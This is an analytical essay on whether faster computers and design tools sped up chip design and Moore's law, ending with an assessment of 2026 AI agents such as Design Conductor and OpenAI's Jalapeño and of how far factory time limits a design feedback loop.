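After the main design automation conference of 2011, Semico wrote that several people there had said the ITRS's well-known cost chart used figures from a single design at one company. Semico objected to applying the figures to the whole industry without saying whether the design was the company's first on a new process, how complex it was, or how much earlier work it reused, though it didn't dispute the figures. The claim about the chart's source is second-hand, and Semico sells market research of its own, but its complaint is reasonable. Investors and chip companies were using the chart to decide whether a new chip was worth attempting.

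A more basic problem is that nobody would have built the chip at the higher design cost. If the organizer chip sold five million copies, a design cost of $15 million would add $3 to each, and $342 million would add $68. The company would have designed a smaller chip, or bought a standard processor and done more of the work in software. The ITRS says that design cost decides which of these is better. The tools' value to the company was the difference in value between the chip it built and the best alternative it could have afforded, which was surely less than $327 million.

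The extra transistors may not have been worth that much to customers either. The ITRS cites T. Claasen's observation that the number of transistors in a product rises exponentially while the product's usefulness rises only linearly. A model that counts transistors gives the later ones the same weight as the first.

Kahng, who had presented the $7.7 billion comparison in 2013, criticised the model in 2018. He wrote that it had an "in-built optimism", because it always assumed that enough new tools would arrive to keep the cost of the example chip within several tens of millions of dollars for the next 15 years. Tool companies had to invent and sell those tools, and nothing tied their progress to the arrival of new process nodes. Kahng wrote that the industry had "badly diverged" from the projected costs. The model's estimate of past savings could still be roughly right, but its prediction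 that better tools would keep costs under control was wrong.

### The $725 million chip

The best-known recent estimate comes from International Business Strategies (IBS), a consulting firm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, IBS put the cost of designing a fairly large 2-nanometre chip at $725 million, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity*, which also relies on IBS, says that development cost almost triples from 7 to 5 nanometres.

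According to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*, the $725 million figure applies to a company that designs the chip from scratch and owns no earlier blocks. Most companies at the leading edge own plenty of them. Others tend to leave out this condition when they repeat the number. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025), citing supply-chain sources, gives it simply as the cost of developing a single 2-nanometre chip.

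Adrian (2025) argues in *What Does Advanced-Process Chip Design Cost?* that the widely quoted figures are too high, since many startups have built advanced chips for much less. One reason is that modern chips often repeat one block many times. The article appeared on a circuit-board supplier's website and isn't strong evidence, but the argument is plausible, especially for AI chips. The conflicting figures also partly describe different kinds of chip. A startup with a simple, repetitive design and bought-in processor cores could pay a small fraction of $725 million even if the IBS estimate is accurate for a large chip designed entirely from scratch.

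Even the high estimate implies a very large gain in productivity. Without software, it is $411 million, which would pay for about 1,400 person-years at $300,000 a year per engineer, including equipment. That is three to seven times the effort that went into the 486, but a large 2-nanometre chip can have more than 10,000 times as many transistors. Much of the gain must come from copying and reuse, and nobody has separated out the part due to faster computers. The total cost of design still rose, as Moore had predicted in 1979.

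### Yearly AI chips

Nvidia and some of its competitors now aim to bring out a new generation of AI chips about once a year. This looks like the acceleration that believers in the feedback loop would expect. But the time between releases isn't the length of a project, because a company can work on several chips at once:

releases per year = projects under way ÷ length of each project in years

If a chip takes three years to design, three overlapping projects will produce one a year. A company that used to release a chip every two years could reach a yearly schedule by doubling the number of projects or by halving their length. Only halving the length would mean that design had become quicker. (A nine-month project, the time reported for an OpenAI chip, would let a single team release one every year.)

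Matt Graham, who manages verification software at Cadence, told Semiconductor Engineering that over the previous year to 18 months, even companies that don't make consumer products had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year. This is at least a sixfold increase. If such a company's projects took two years each, it used to have one or two under way at a time and would now need eight to ten. To avoid running more projects at once, it would have to finish each one in about four months. A fall from two years to four months would be obvious in the surveys, and 75% of projects were late in 2024.

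An increase in parallel projects is therefore the much more likely explanation. Graham attributed the change to companies making different chips for different uses instead of one general-purpose chip. These chips can share most of their blocks, so each takes less new work than a design from scratch. Graham also said that "no one is staffing up to do four times more tape-outs". If so, the same engineers must be getting more done, doing less work on each chip, or both. Better tools and reuse could explain why they get more done, and the growing number of respins suggests that they are also doing somewhat less work on each chip.

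This evidence is one manager's impression of the tool company's customers. The leading AI chipmakers may work differently and could be adding whole teams, since they can afford to. To find out whether their projects have become shorter, we would need to know when work on each chip began, but companies usually announce only when a chip will go on sale.

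## Whether design or manufacturing set the pace of progress

If design teams that finished early usually had to wait for the factory, better computers could have made design much faster with little effect on progress in computing. But if factories could put more transistors on a chip than designers could use, faster design would have sped up progress.

### The case for manufacturing

Most of the growth in the number of transistors per chip came from making transistors smaller. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) covers 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. In the 25 years after the 386, the number of transistors on a processor rose 16,000-fold. Smaller features account for a factor of almost 4,000, and bigger chips and denser layouts account for the remaining factor of four.

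Smaller transistors were also cheaper. In the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), Robert Doering of Texas Instruments explains that the cost of making a square centimetre of silicon rose slowly, while the number of transistors on it rose fast. Doering projected that the cost of each transistor would fall by about 18% a year.

Delays to Intel's 10-nanometre manufacturing process held back its new processor designs. In 2013 Intel claimed the process would be ready by 2015, according to Data Center Dynamics. The date slipped to 2016, then to 2017, and then again. Intel's next main processor design, Sunny Cove, was due in late 2019. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel Unveils Sunny Cove, Gen11 Graphics, Xe Discrete GPU, 3D Stacking*, Raja Koduri and Jim Keller of Intel said the company had excellent designs, but "it was all sitting in the 10nm process node".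 Phil Goetz had suspected a similar limit at 45 nanometres.

Koduri and Keller also said the same designs would have given Intel better chips on its older 14-nanometre process. So the factory delayed these designs partly because Intel had tied them to one process, a practice it planned to end.

The industry spent far more on manufacturing than on design, but this is only weak evidence that manufacturing set the pace, because factories cost a lot whether or not they are the bottleneck. The ITRS wrote in 2001 that investment in process technology had "by far dominated" investment in design technology, and Kahng and colleagues found that the EDA industry's revenue had stayed at just over 2% of chip revenue for two decades. The ITRS was complaining that the industry neglected design, and Kahng likewise wrote in *Design-Process Integration and Shared Red Bricks* that design technology had too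 few resources for the demands on it.

### The case for design

The 2001 ITRS also noted that manufacturing a chip takes weeks, with little uncertainty, whereas designing and verifying one takes months or years, with high uncertainty. The ITRS (2007) repeated the comparison. Design therefore takes most of the time between the decision to make a chip and the first working copy.

But those weeks cover only the time a chip spends in a factory that already has a working process. Developing the process takes years, as Intel found, so the short time in the factory doesn't mean design set the pace of Moore's law.

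The ITRS projected that better tools would shorten projects only a little. Its targets for 2001 to 2016 called for each designer on a ten-person team to go from 1.2 million logic transistors a year to 117 million, a roughly hundredfold gain, or 36% a year. Over the same period, the time to design a new chip would fall only from 12 months to 9, because nearly all of the gain would go into bigger chips.

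A 2018 column in EE Journal makes the boldest claim for design, that design automation rather than lithography is the "true enabler of Moore's Law". Its best argument is that EDA companies wrote the software that corrects masks and the software that splits a dense layer between several masks, both of which it calls essential for the newest manufacturing processes. Some of the progress usually credited to factories therefore depended on design software and the computers that ran it.

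### The design capability gap

The ITRS's *System Drivers Abstract* (2013) describes a "design capability gap" in how tightly designers pack transistors onto a chip. Each new process node allowed twice as many transistors in the same area, but since 2007 actual products had fit only 1.6 times as many. This gap is different from the older design productivity gap, which was about how many transistors an engineer could design.

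The loss compounds. After three nodes, or about six years, the density of a real chip as a share of what the process allowed would be

(1.6 / 2)³ ≈ 0.51

Designers were using about half of the density improvement that the factories had delivered. Density grew by 26% a year instead of 41%.

In *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, Chan, Kahng and colleagues checked the roadmap against detailed analyses of commercial chips by Chipworks, a firm that takes chips apart. The basic memory cell and a simple logic gate had shrunk at least as fast as the process's smallest features, which suggests that chips were losing most of the space elsewhere. The ITRS lists several possible reasons, including empty areas, power wiring, wider spacing for reliability, and cells several times larger than the smallest available.

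Kahng (2014), in *Lithography-Induced Limits to Scaling of Design Quality*, asked how much of the gap lithography caused. Lithography clearly caused some of it. A flip-flop, which stores one bit, should have needed half as much area at 14 nanometres as at 20. When the factory had to print each layer with two masks, the flip-flop needed 84% as much, and no layout program could have recovered all of the lost reduction.

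Kahng thought that weaknesses in design methods and tools might well matter more than problems in manufacturing. For example, the insulation between neighbouring wires wears out while the wires carry opposite signals, and the usual check assumes that they always do. When Kahng and a colleague estimated how often the signals would really differ, the predicted lifetime of four test designs was 1.7 to 2.8 times as long. Designers who rely on the usual check may therefore space the wires farther apart than necessary. Better analysis could recover some of this space without changing the manufacturing process.

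Danowitz and colleagues also found that, relative to feature size, transistor density had fallen by roughly half since 2005. Chan and colleagues used the same database, so the two findings aren't independent. Danowitz and colleagues suspected stricter layout rules, sturdier circuits and a smaller share of the chip used for cache. Less cache would lower density even if designers wasted no space, because cache packs transistors more tightly than logic does.

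The ITRS hoped that better design could recover one node's worth of density by about 2019, though it called this optimistic. In 2018 Kahng still described the gap as growing, because designers had to leave larger margins to allow for unpredictable tools.

### Faster transistors and better processors

Transistor counts don't show how much faster computers became. To separate the effect of better transistors from that of better design, Danowitz and colleagues estimated how fast an old processor would run if a modern factory made it. They measured the speed of a process by the delay of one inverter driving four others like it:

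new clock speed = old clock speed × (old gate delay / new gate delay)

Suppose a 100-megahertz processor has gates that take 200 picoseconds. The same design would run at 400 megahertz in a process whose gates take 50 picoseconds. If its successor is ten times as fast as the original, faster transistors account for a factor of 4 and better design accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5.

Memory complicates this, because main memory sped up much less than processors did. Danowitz and colleagues assumed the old processor would get four times as much cache each time its clock speed doubled, so that it would spend the same share of its time waiting for memory. They also converted scores from older benchmarks to their equivalents on a 2006 benchmark and ignored wire delays.

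They found that faster transistors and better design had contributed nearly equally to the gains since the 386. Design and software together had made processors about 100 times as fast, a gain of 20% a year over 25 years. Faster gates alone would have raised clock speeds only about 30-fold from the first 386, to around 500 megahertz in 2012, so design may have contributed somewhat more than half.

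Design tools can explain only part of the hundredfold gain. Another part came from compilers, which raised scores on one program in the benchmark 18-fold with no change to the hardware. Much of the rest came from ideas such as running several instructions at once, and we can't tell how many of those ideas engineers could have used with older tools.

The design gains also needed the extra transistors that manufacturing supplied. With gate speed held constant, performance rose roughly as the number of transistors to the power 0.37, so twice as many transistors went with 29% more performance, and a thousandfold increase would give only a 13-fold gain. With only the 386's 275,000 transistors, designers could hardly have made the chip 100 times as fast. But without new designs, the extra transistors would have done little to speed up a single program. So the even split doesn't mean that either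 half could have happened alone.

### How much research Moore's law took

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that the number of researchers the chip industry's research spending could have paid for rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. If better computers had made chip research easier overall, even a steady number of researchers should have produced faster and faster progress. The paper calculated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers. With other ways of counting the industry's spending, the rise was between 8-fold and 26-fold.

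This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's model with growing resources, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to those resources. Under that model, an 18-fold rise in research effort should have cut the doubling time from two years to six weeks.

Computers may still have helped chip researchers a lot, but the problems got harder faster than the help increased. Bloom and colleagues note that useful ideas from other fields would show up in their figures as higher research productivity, and the same should be true of better computers. The 18-fold rise in research effort is therefore what was still needed after any such help. If computers had made each researcher three times as productive, the work would have become 54 times as hard.

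Progress in manufacturing also became harder. The blog Nintil repeated the calculation with only the equipment makers and TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design. Their research effort still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015, or 11% a year.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that constant exponential growth is an odd standard, since each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before. That is a fair criticism of the claim that ideas are getting "harder" to find. It doesn't help Kurzweil's model, because that model itself predicts exponential growth even without extra researchers.

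### If design tools had stopped improving

In 2001, the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated for the ITRS that completing a million gates of logic took about 250 designer-years in 1990 and 11 by 2001. A chip with 3 million gates would therefore have needed 750 designer-years with the methods of 1990, instead of 33.

Design tools produced only part of the productivity gain. By the same estimates, reusing blocks raised productivity about sixfold, while better place and route and a more tightly integrated set of design tools together raised it 2.3-fold. Engineers with broader skills account for the rest. If the software had not improved while reuse continued, the chip would have needed about 75 designer-years, assuming the old software could have handled such a large chip.

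We can only infer what would have followed. Companies would probably have made smaller chips, or filled large ones with memory and copies of a few simple blocks. Processors would still have become faster as transistors improved, by perhaps 15 to 20% a year if the split by Danowitz and colleagues is about right. Even unchanged tools would have run faster on each new computer, so the feedback loop would have continued, but more weakly.

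Manufacturing would probably have suffered too, though later. Old layout tools would have failed on new processes, as some did at 28 nanometres. Without mask correction, factories would have struggled to print the smallest features. With fewer new designs to fill their factories, chipmakers would also have had less money for the next process. I suspect progress would have slowed severely within a few nodes, with memory chips affected least.

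### If design tools had improved twice as fast

If processor designers' productivity had grown by 42% a year, twice the figure in the 1997 roadmap, it would have matched a doubling of transistors every two years, so teams could have stayed the same size. It seems likely that companies would then have designed more kinds of chips and that more small companies could have afforded to design their own.

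Better design tools would probably have had a much smaller effect on the pace of computing. They might have closed the design capability gap, which would have roughly doubled chip density in 2013. After that, density could have grown only as fast as the manufacturing process allowed.

Shorter projects would also have brought mainly a one-off gain. Kahng and colleagues describe a programme by DARPA, the American military research agency, that aimed to cut the design time of certain complex chips from years to months. One proposed route would have cut it from 130 weeks to 30. If a week is worth 1% of performance, those 100 weeks are worth a factor of 2.7. But a company can gain them only once, because the next chip would also arrive 100 weeks early, leaving the interval between the two unchanged.

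Faster design could have kept adding to growth mainly through better architecture, though with diminishing returns if designers had no more transistors to work with. Better tools could also have made it easier to move a design from one process to another. They might have let Intel sell its finished designs on 14 nanometres while it waited for its 10-nanometre process, though they wouldn't have fixed that process.

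## Whether AI agents that design chips strengthen the feedback

Until recently, better computers sped up engineers' simulations and layouts but not their thinking. An AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results, can now do part of that thinking. In chip design, it writes the RTL, runs the simulator, reads the error reports, corrects its code and changes the settings of the layout software.

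The agent also runs on chips, sometimes on the same kind of chip it is designing. A faster chip can therefore speed up the agent as well as the tools. This brings chip design somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's imaginary company, whose engineers run on the chips they design.

If agents take over most of the engineers' work, most of the time before tape-out becomes computing time, so faster computers could shorten projects more. By the waiting-time formula, doubling computer speed shortens a project by 12.5% if 25% of its length is spent waiting for computers, and by 40% if that share rises to 80%.

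There is also more money to save. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an analysis for investors, puts the labour cost of chip design at more than $80 billion a year, about seven times De Micheli's figure for the whole EDA business.

### Design Conductor's 12-hour processor

In 2018 DARPA set a goal of software that could lay out a chip within 24 hours with no human involved. A team led by Andrew Kahng in San Diego responded with OpenROAD, a free and open-source set of tools that turns RTL into a finished layout. The tools would replace the specialists who operate layout software, but somebody still had to write and verify the RTL. AlphaChip automated less, since it places only the large blocks. OpenROAD later proved very useful for agents, which can run it any number of times without paying for a licence.

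The startup Verkor built an agent that does the earlier steps too. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the agent received a 219-word document specifying a small processor. The processor had to run the basic RISC-V instruction set, which anyone can use for free, plus multiplication instructions, and work on up to five instructions at once, each at a different stage. It should average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, with a target speed of 1.6 gigahertz. The agent also had manuals, OpenROAD, and Spike, a program that imitates a RISC-V processor and so provides the right answers for any test.

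Design Conductor began by writing a proposal that described each of the five stages. A second copy of the agent reviewed parts of the proposal by tracing instructions through the processor one clock cycle at a time. Design Conductor then wrote each module and its tests, and corrected the module until it passed. Next it joined the modules, ran test programs on the simulated processor and on Spike, and compared the results.

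One of these comparisons failed at the third value the processor wrote. The agent converted the simulator's record of 403 signals into a table and wrote a short Python script to search it. It found that the processor had correctly jumped to another part of the program it was running, but had already fetched the instruction after the jump and failed to discard it. That instruction then wrote a value it should not have written. The agent traced the fault to the logic that discards such instructions, fixed it and reran the tests. A human engineer would have worked in much the same way.

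Once the tests passed, the agent laid out the processor, read the timing reports, changed the RTL to shorten the slowest paths and repeated the process. It took several versions to a complete layout. Some lost two clock cycles after a jump and others lost one. The layouts showed that the one-cycle design was fast enough despite its longer signal path.

After 12 hours, the best version ran at 1.48 gigahertz, 7.5% below the target. Its score on CoreMark, a small benchmark, was about the same as that of the Celeron SU2300, an Intel laptop processor that Krishna and colleagues date to 2011. This comparison overstates the agent's achievement, because Intel made that Celeron at 45 nanometres, while the new processor's speed was calculated for a 7-nanometre process that exists only for academic use. Much of the speed would come from the smaller transistors. The design also leaves out the caches.

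Verkor hasn't published what the run cost. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* reports that it took "many tens of billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes). But Krishna and colleagues give this figure as the number of tokens such a system must be able to handle, not how many this run used.

A processor similar to Verkor's can cost very little to design. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu used publicly available Claude models and OpenROAD on a single desktop computer. Four runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes in total and cost $9.80 in tokens. They produced a simple reference processor and then a five-stage one that reached 1.50 gigahertz on the same academic process, or 1.55 at its limit. Hsu's processor has no multiplier, so it is easier to design than Verkor's. All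 four runs relied on the same 40 short test programs.

Design Conductor sometimes mistakenly read RTL as if the lines ran one after another, like an ordinary program, when they describe circuits that all work at the same time. It once wrongly concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter signal path. When the processor missed its timing target, the agent tried to add pipeline stages before looking for a simpler cause. It eventually corrected errors like these using the timing reports, but it used extra tokens to do so.

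Gaps in the specification were more serious. When it left out the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. No tool would have reported an error, because the processor still met the specification. Krishna and colleagues therefore think that experienced architects will still have to guide such systems, and Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of five to ten experts for a commercial chip.

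### Larger designs later in 2026

Five-stage processors are a standard teaching example, and the models' training data may have included many of them. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, gave Verkor's next system a harder test. They asked for a circuit to speed up AI language models using TurboQuant, a method that Google had announced on 24 March 2026 for compressing the data these models keep in memory. They knew of no hardware for it. By early May the agent had designed an architecture, written and tested the RTL, and laid the circuit out for an FPGA running at 125 megahertz.

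| Design | Cost of tokens (first processor = 1) | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| First processor | 1 | 12 hours |
| Floating-point adder | 2.1 | 9 hours |
| New feature for a network switch | 0.8 | about 4 hours |
| Encryption circuit | 4 | 48 hours |
| TurboQuant accelerator | 12 | 80 hours |

The adder is a tiny circuit, yet it cost twice as much to design as a whole processor. The agent spent most of its effort testing it with 918,000 inputs. Cost seems to depend more on how hard a design is to check and how fast it has to run than on its size. Across the projects, verification and timing used the most tokens, and they also take human teams the most time.

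Krishna and colleagues say that their new system can handle tasks 80 times as large as the old one could, though they don't explain how they measure size. They tested the old system in December 2025 and built the new one around models released in April 2026. Most of the improvement came from better models and a better program for managing them, since five months is too short for a new generation of chips to explain much of it. Training those models took a lot of computing, so Tyler would count the improvement as part of the loop, even though it didn't come from running the same agent on a faster machine.

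Architect Labs has come closest to showing the loop on a single device. The company says two people wrote the specification for Redwood, an AI accelerator for robots and drones, and its AI system designed and verified the accelerator in under two weeks. Redwood now runs language models on an FPGA at 250 megahertz. iFeng's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026) reports that one of these models then found improvements to Redwood's timing and software.

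So a chip has already run a model that improved the chip. But Architect Labs doesn't say how large the improvements were, and the same model could presumably have found them while running on an Nvidia chip. The feedback would be strong only if Redwood made the next design arrive sooner or turn out better than it otherwise would.

The company also says that Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. This figure is a projection from the FPGA to a Samsung 8-nanometre process. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) describes the project as still "a prototype and a projection". The parts the AI reportedly produced include RTL, tests, firmware and drivers, but not the chip layout that a factory would need.

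Architect Labs says its tests covered over 95% of the code and functions of every block, and that no bugs appeared on the FPGA. That is a good result for two weeks of work. But the Pentium's division bug was in only five of the 2,048 entries in one table, and a bug that small could easily be in the part the tests didn't cover. It could also be in the part they did, because running a line of code doesn't show that it gives the right answer for every input.

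Several newer projects go further in some respects. The system in *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) turned a written RISC-V specification into the layout of a very small complete system without human help after the start, and the layout passed the usual physical checks. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote the RTL and tested it on an FPGA, but a person set the goals, suggested the main architectural ideas and decided when to stop.

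Agents have also tried to invent the architecture themselves. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that a new design called Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor core in tests before manufacture. The advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 programs that AI hadn't tuned. If a manufactured chip achieves even half of that, agents could contribute to progress in architecture, which faster layout software does little to improve.

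The tool companies are selling agents too. Cadence has an autonomous one, and Synopsys has announced a platform with seven specialised agents, which it plans to make generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026).

Agents do not seem to have designed any manufactured chip from start to finish yet. An AI-designed chip does exist in silicon, however, contrary to what Tom's Hardware writes. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a processor that a program generated from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without an agent. TechPowerUp reports that the processor went to tape-out at 65 nanometres and ran at 300 megahertz. The program needed less than 5 hours, compared with about 5,000 hours of human work for an equivalent design. But the processor performed only about as well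 as a 1991 version of Intel's 486, so few customers would want it.

### Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a far more important chip commercially, and people designed it with help from AI. It is meant for running finished AI models (inference), not for training new ones. OpenAI (2026) says the company and the chipmaker Broadcom went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI believes is the fastest development ever of an advanced high-performance chip of this kind.

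In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the team's first hires in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI's count of nine months to tape-out would start in February 2025. Both figures can be right if OpenAI spent the first seven months or so hiring people and deciding what to build. But Shan and colleagues also say that design work began in mid-2024, so OpenAI may have left some early architecture work out of its count.

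How Jalapeño compares with other chips depends on the starting point used to measure its development time. Krishna and colleagues say a leading-edge chip usually takes 18 to 36 months. Compared with 18 months, Jalapeño took half the time if the count is nine months, but only 11% less if it is 16. Huxiu's claim that AI is cutting design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year uses Jalapeño as an example, so it also depends on the starting point.

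OpenAI says that its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process", without saying which parts or how much time this saved. The most specific figures come from Shan and colleagues. OpenAI told them that AI assistance made the matrix engines 10% smaller and the vector units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, 8% smaller. If these blocks fill half of the chip, the saving is 4 to 5% of its area. That is useful, but with the noisy layout tools Kahng described, a tiny change in the target frequency can change a design's area by 6%.

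The models available at the time were also much weaker than today's. OpenAI finished this version in November 2025, around when Verkor found that agents were good at implementing a design but poor at architectural choices. AI is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the chip took only nine months. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* gives much of the credit to Broadcom, which had spent years building custom AI chips and a decade on advanced packaging. Shan and colleagues think Jalapeño shows AI is speeding up chip design, but they also mention a strong team, sensible design decisions and a lot of money.

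AI may have helped more after Jalapeño came back from the factory. A new accelerator needs kernels, the small, heavily tuned programs that do its calculations. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote kernels for one unfamiliar type of model without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. In less than two weeks, Jalapeño's throughput more than doubled at some settings. Chips often perform badly at first because their software isn't ready, so using AI to write kernels could make a new chip useful sooner, even if its design takes as long as before.

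OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip does more AI work for the same power while responding faster. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and found Jalapeño more efficient than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, though OpenAI supplied the numbers and the tests used fairly short conversations.

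OpenAI has already run one of its Codex models on Jalapeño. If later versions help design the next chip while running on this one, the feedback loop will be complete. Jalapeño can make design agents cheaper and faster. However, Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for training, so developing better agents still requires other companies' chips.

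Two of AlphaChip's creators founded Ricursive, whose stated purpose is to close the loop between AI and hardware. Huxiu reports that investors value the company at $4 billion. In *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, Ricursive says it spent $32 million developing a language model, a version of which powers its chip design platform. The company has tailored the model to run well on Nvidia's chips but hasn't yet presented a chip designed for it.

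### What still takes time

Agents can't make the design tools run faster, so even an agent that thought ten times as fast would have to wait for them. In Hsu's shortest run, the agent only repeated the layout and its checks with a tighter timing limit, which took 12 minutes for roughly 12,600 cells. A block of 2 million cells would take about 32 hours at the same rate per cell, and probably longer, since layout time tends to grow faster than size. Architect Labs can rebuild and recheck Redwood within 48 hours of a change to the specification, except for runs on the full chip, which depend on the speed of the tools.

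The agents and the tools also need different hardware. Agents run mainly on AI accelerators, while many simulations still depend on fast individual processor cores, which is why NVIDIA is using its Vera processor for them. A better accelerator would not speed up those simulations. The feedback can reach full strength only if both kinds of chip improve, or if programmers move more of the design software onto accelerators, as they did with DREAMPlace.

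Verkor was short of ordinary computing power for its TurboQuant accelerator. It had so few simulation servers that it could test a complete language model on only 64 tokens of text at a time. Krishna and colleagues say an emulator or a large group of servers would have allowed something like 32,000. More computers would clearly have produced a better-tested design in this project.

Human review also takes time, and Krishna and colleagues found that it was the main bottleneck for their newer system. Companies could let agents review each other's work, as Verkor already does to some extent, but two copies of one model may make the same mistake. Spike provided an independent standard of correctness for the first processor. A new kind of chip has no such standard, so somebody has to decide what the right answers are before an agent can check against them. Few companies will skip that step when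 masks for the newest process cost more than $30 million.

After tape-out, the factory has to make the chip. Shan and colleagues wrote in late August 2026 that OpenAI had been testing real Jalapeño chips for only three months, which implies that the first working chips came about six months after tape-out. A revised version, with roughly 25% better performance per watt, was already in the factory. OpenAI expects to have a few systems in use in 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the production at the end of 2027, more than two years after tape-out.

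Krishna and colleagues predict that agents will let teams design the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36, a sixfold speedup. Including the six months it takes to get the first chips back from the factory, the total would fall from 24–42 months to 9–12, about a threefold speedup.

A similar calculation shows how far the factory limits Yudkowsky's scenario. Suppose the first generation takes 16 months to design, as Jalapeño did by the longer count, and each new chip doubles the speed of all design work on the next. This is very generous, because it assumes that the tools and reviewers speed up too.

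| Generation | Design | Until first working chips | Until large-scale production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 months | 22 months | 41 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 14 months | 33 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 10 months | 29 months |
| 4 | 2 months | 8 months | 27 months |
| Limit | 0 | 6 months | 25 months |

Here the time for each doubling shrinks towards the time the factory needs, rather than towards zero as in Yudkowsky's equation. Progress could become more than three times as fast if a company can run its agents on the first few working chips, or about 1.6 times as fast if it has to wait until it has enough chips to replace the old ones. Either would be a large acceleration for this industry, but it would happen only once unless AI also speeds up manufacturing.

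The table also assumes that every generation is twice as fast as the last. Designers can't keep doubling speed for long without more or better transistors, so they would soon depend on the next process node again.

### What each view predicts

Kurzweil's model would describe agents better than it described human engineers. If he is right, each generation of AI chips will need less time and fewer people than the last. OpenAI is well into designing a successor to Jalapeño and has begun planning a third chip. His view would be supported if the successor took clearly less than 16 months from the start of work to tape-out, without a much larger team. Frequent releases alone wouldn't support it, because OpenAI is working on several generations at once.

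People who think that design tools only kept pace with growing chips would expect companies to use the gain for more ambitious projects. Krishna and colleagues partly agree, since they imagine that teams of 100 or more will split up and explore many designs at once. Companies would make more kinds of chips, including some for markets that are too small today, but a typical large project would still take a year or two and finish late. If this happens, the industry surveys should show it by the end of the decade.

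Yudkowsky argued that the feedback is weak because engineers' brains don't get faster when their computers do. That reason no longer holds for the work that agents do. Someone could consistently believe that computers from 2018 would barely have helped Intel in 2008 and that better AI chips will greatly speed up design from now on. The remaining argument for weak feedback is that manufacturing limits the pace of progress. If so, agents will improve architecture and lower design costs, while transistor density will continue to grow at about the rate the factories allow.

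Agents also make it possible to run the experiment that was never practical with people. Unlike a human team, an agent can design a chip twice from the same specification without remembering the first attempt. Researchers could give one agent the same tools and task on two generations of computers, repeat each run many times, and measure how much sooner it finishes or how much better the result is on the newer computers. At Hsu's prices, a hundred runs designing a small processor would cost a few hundred dollars.
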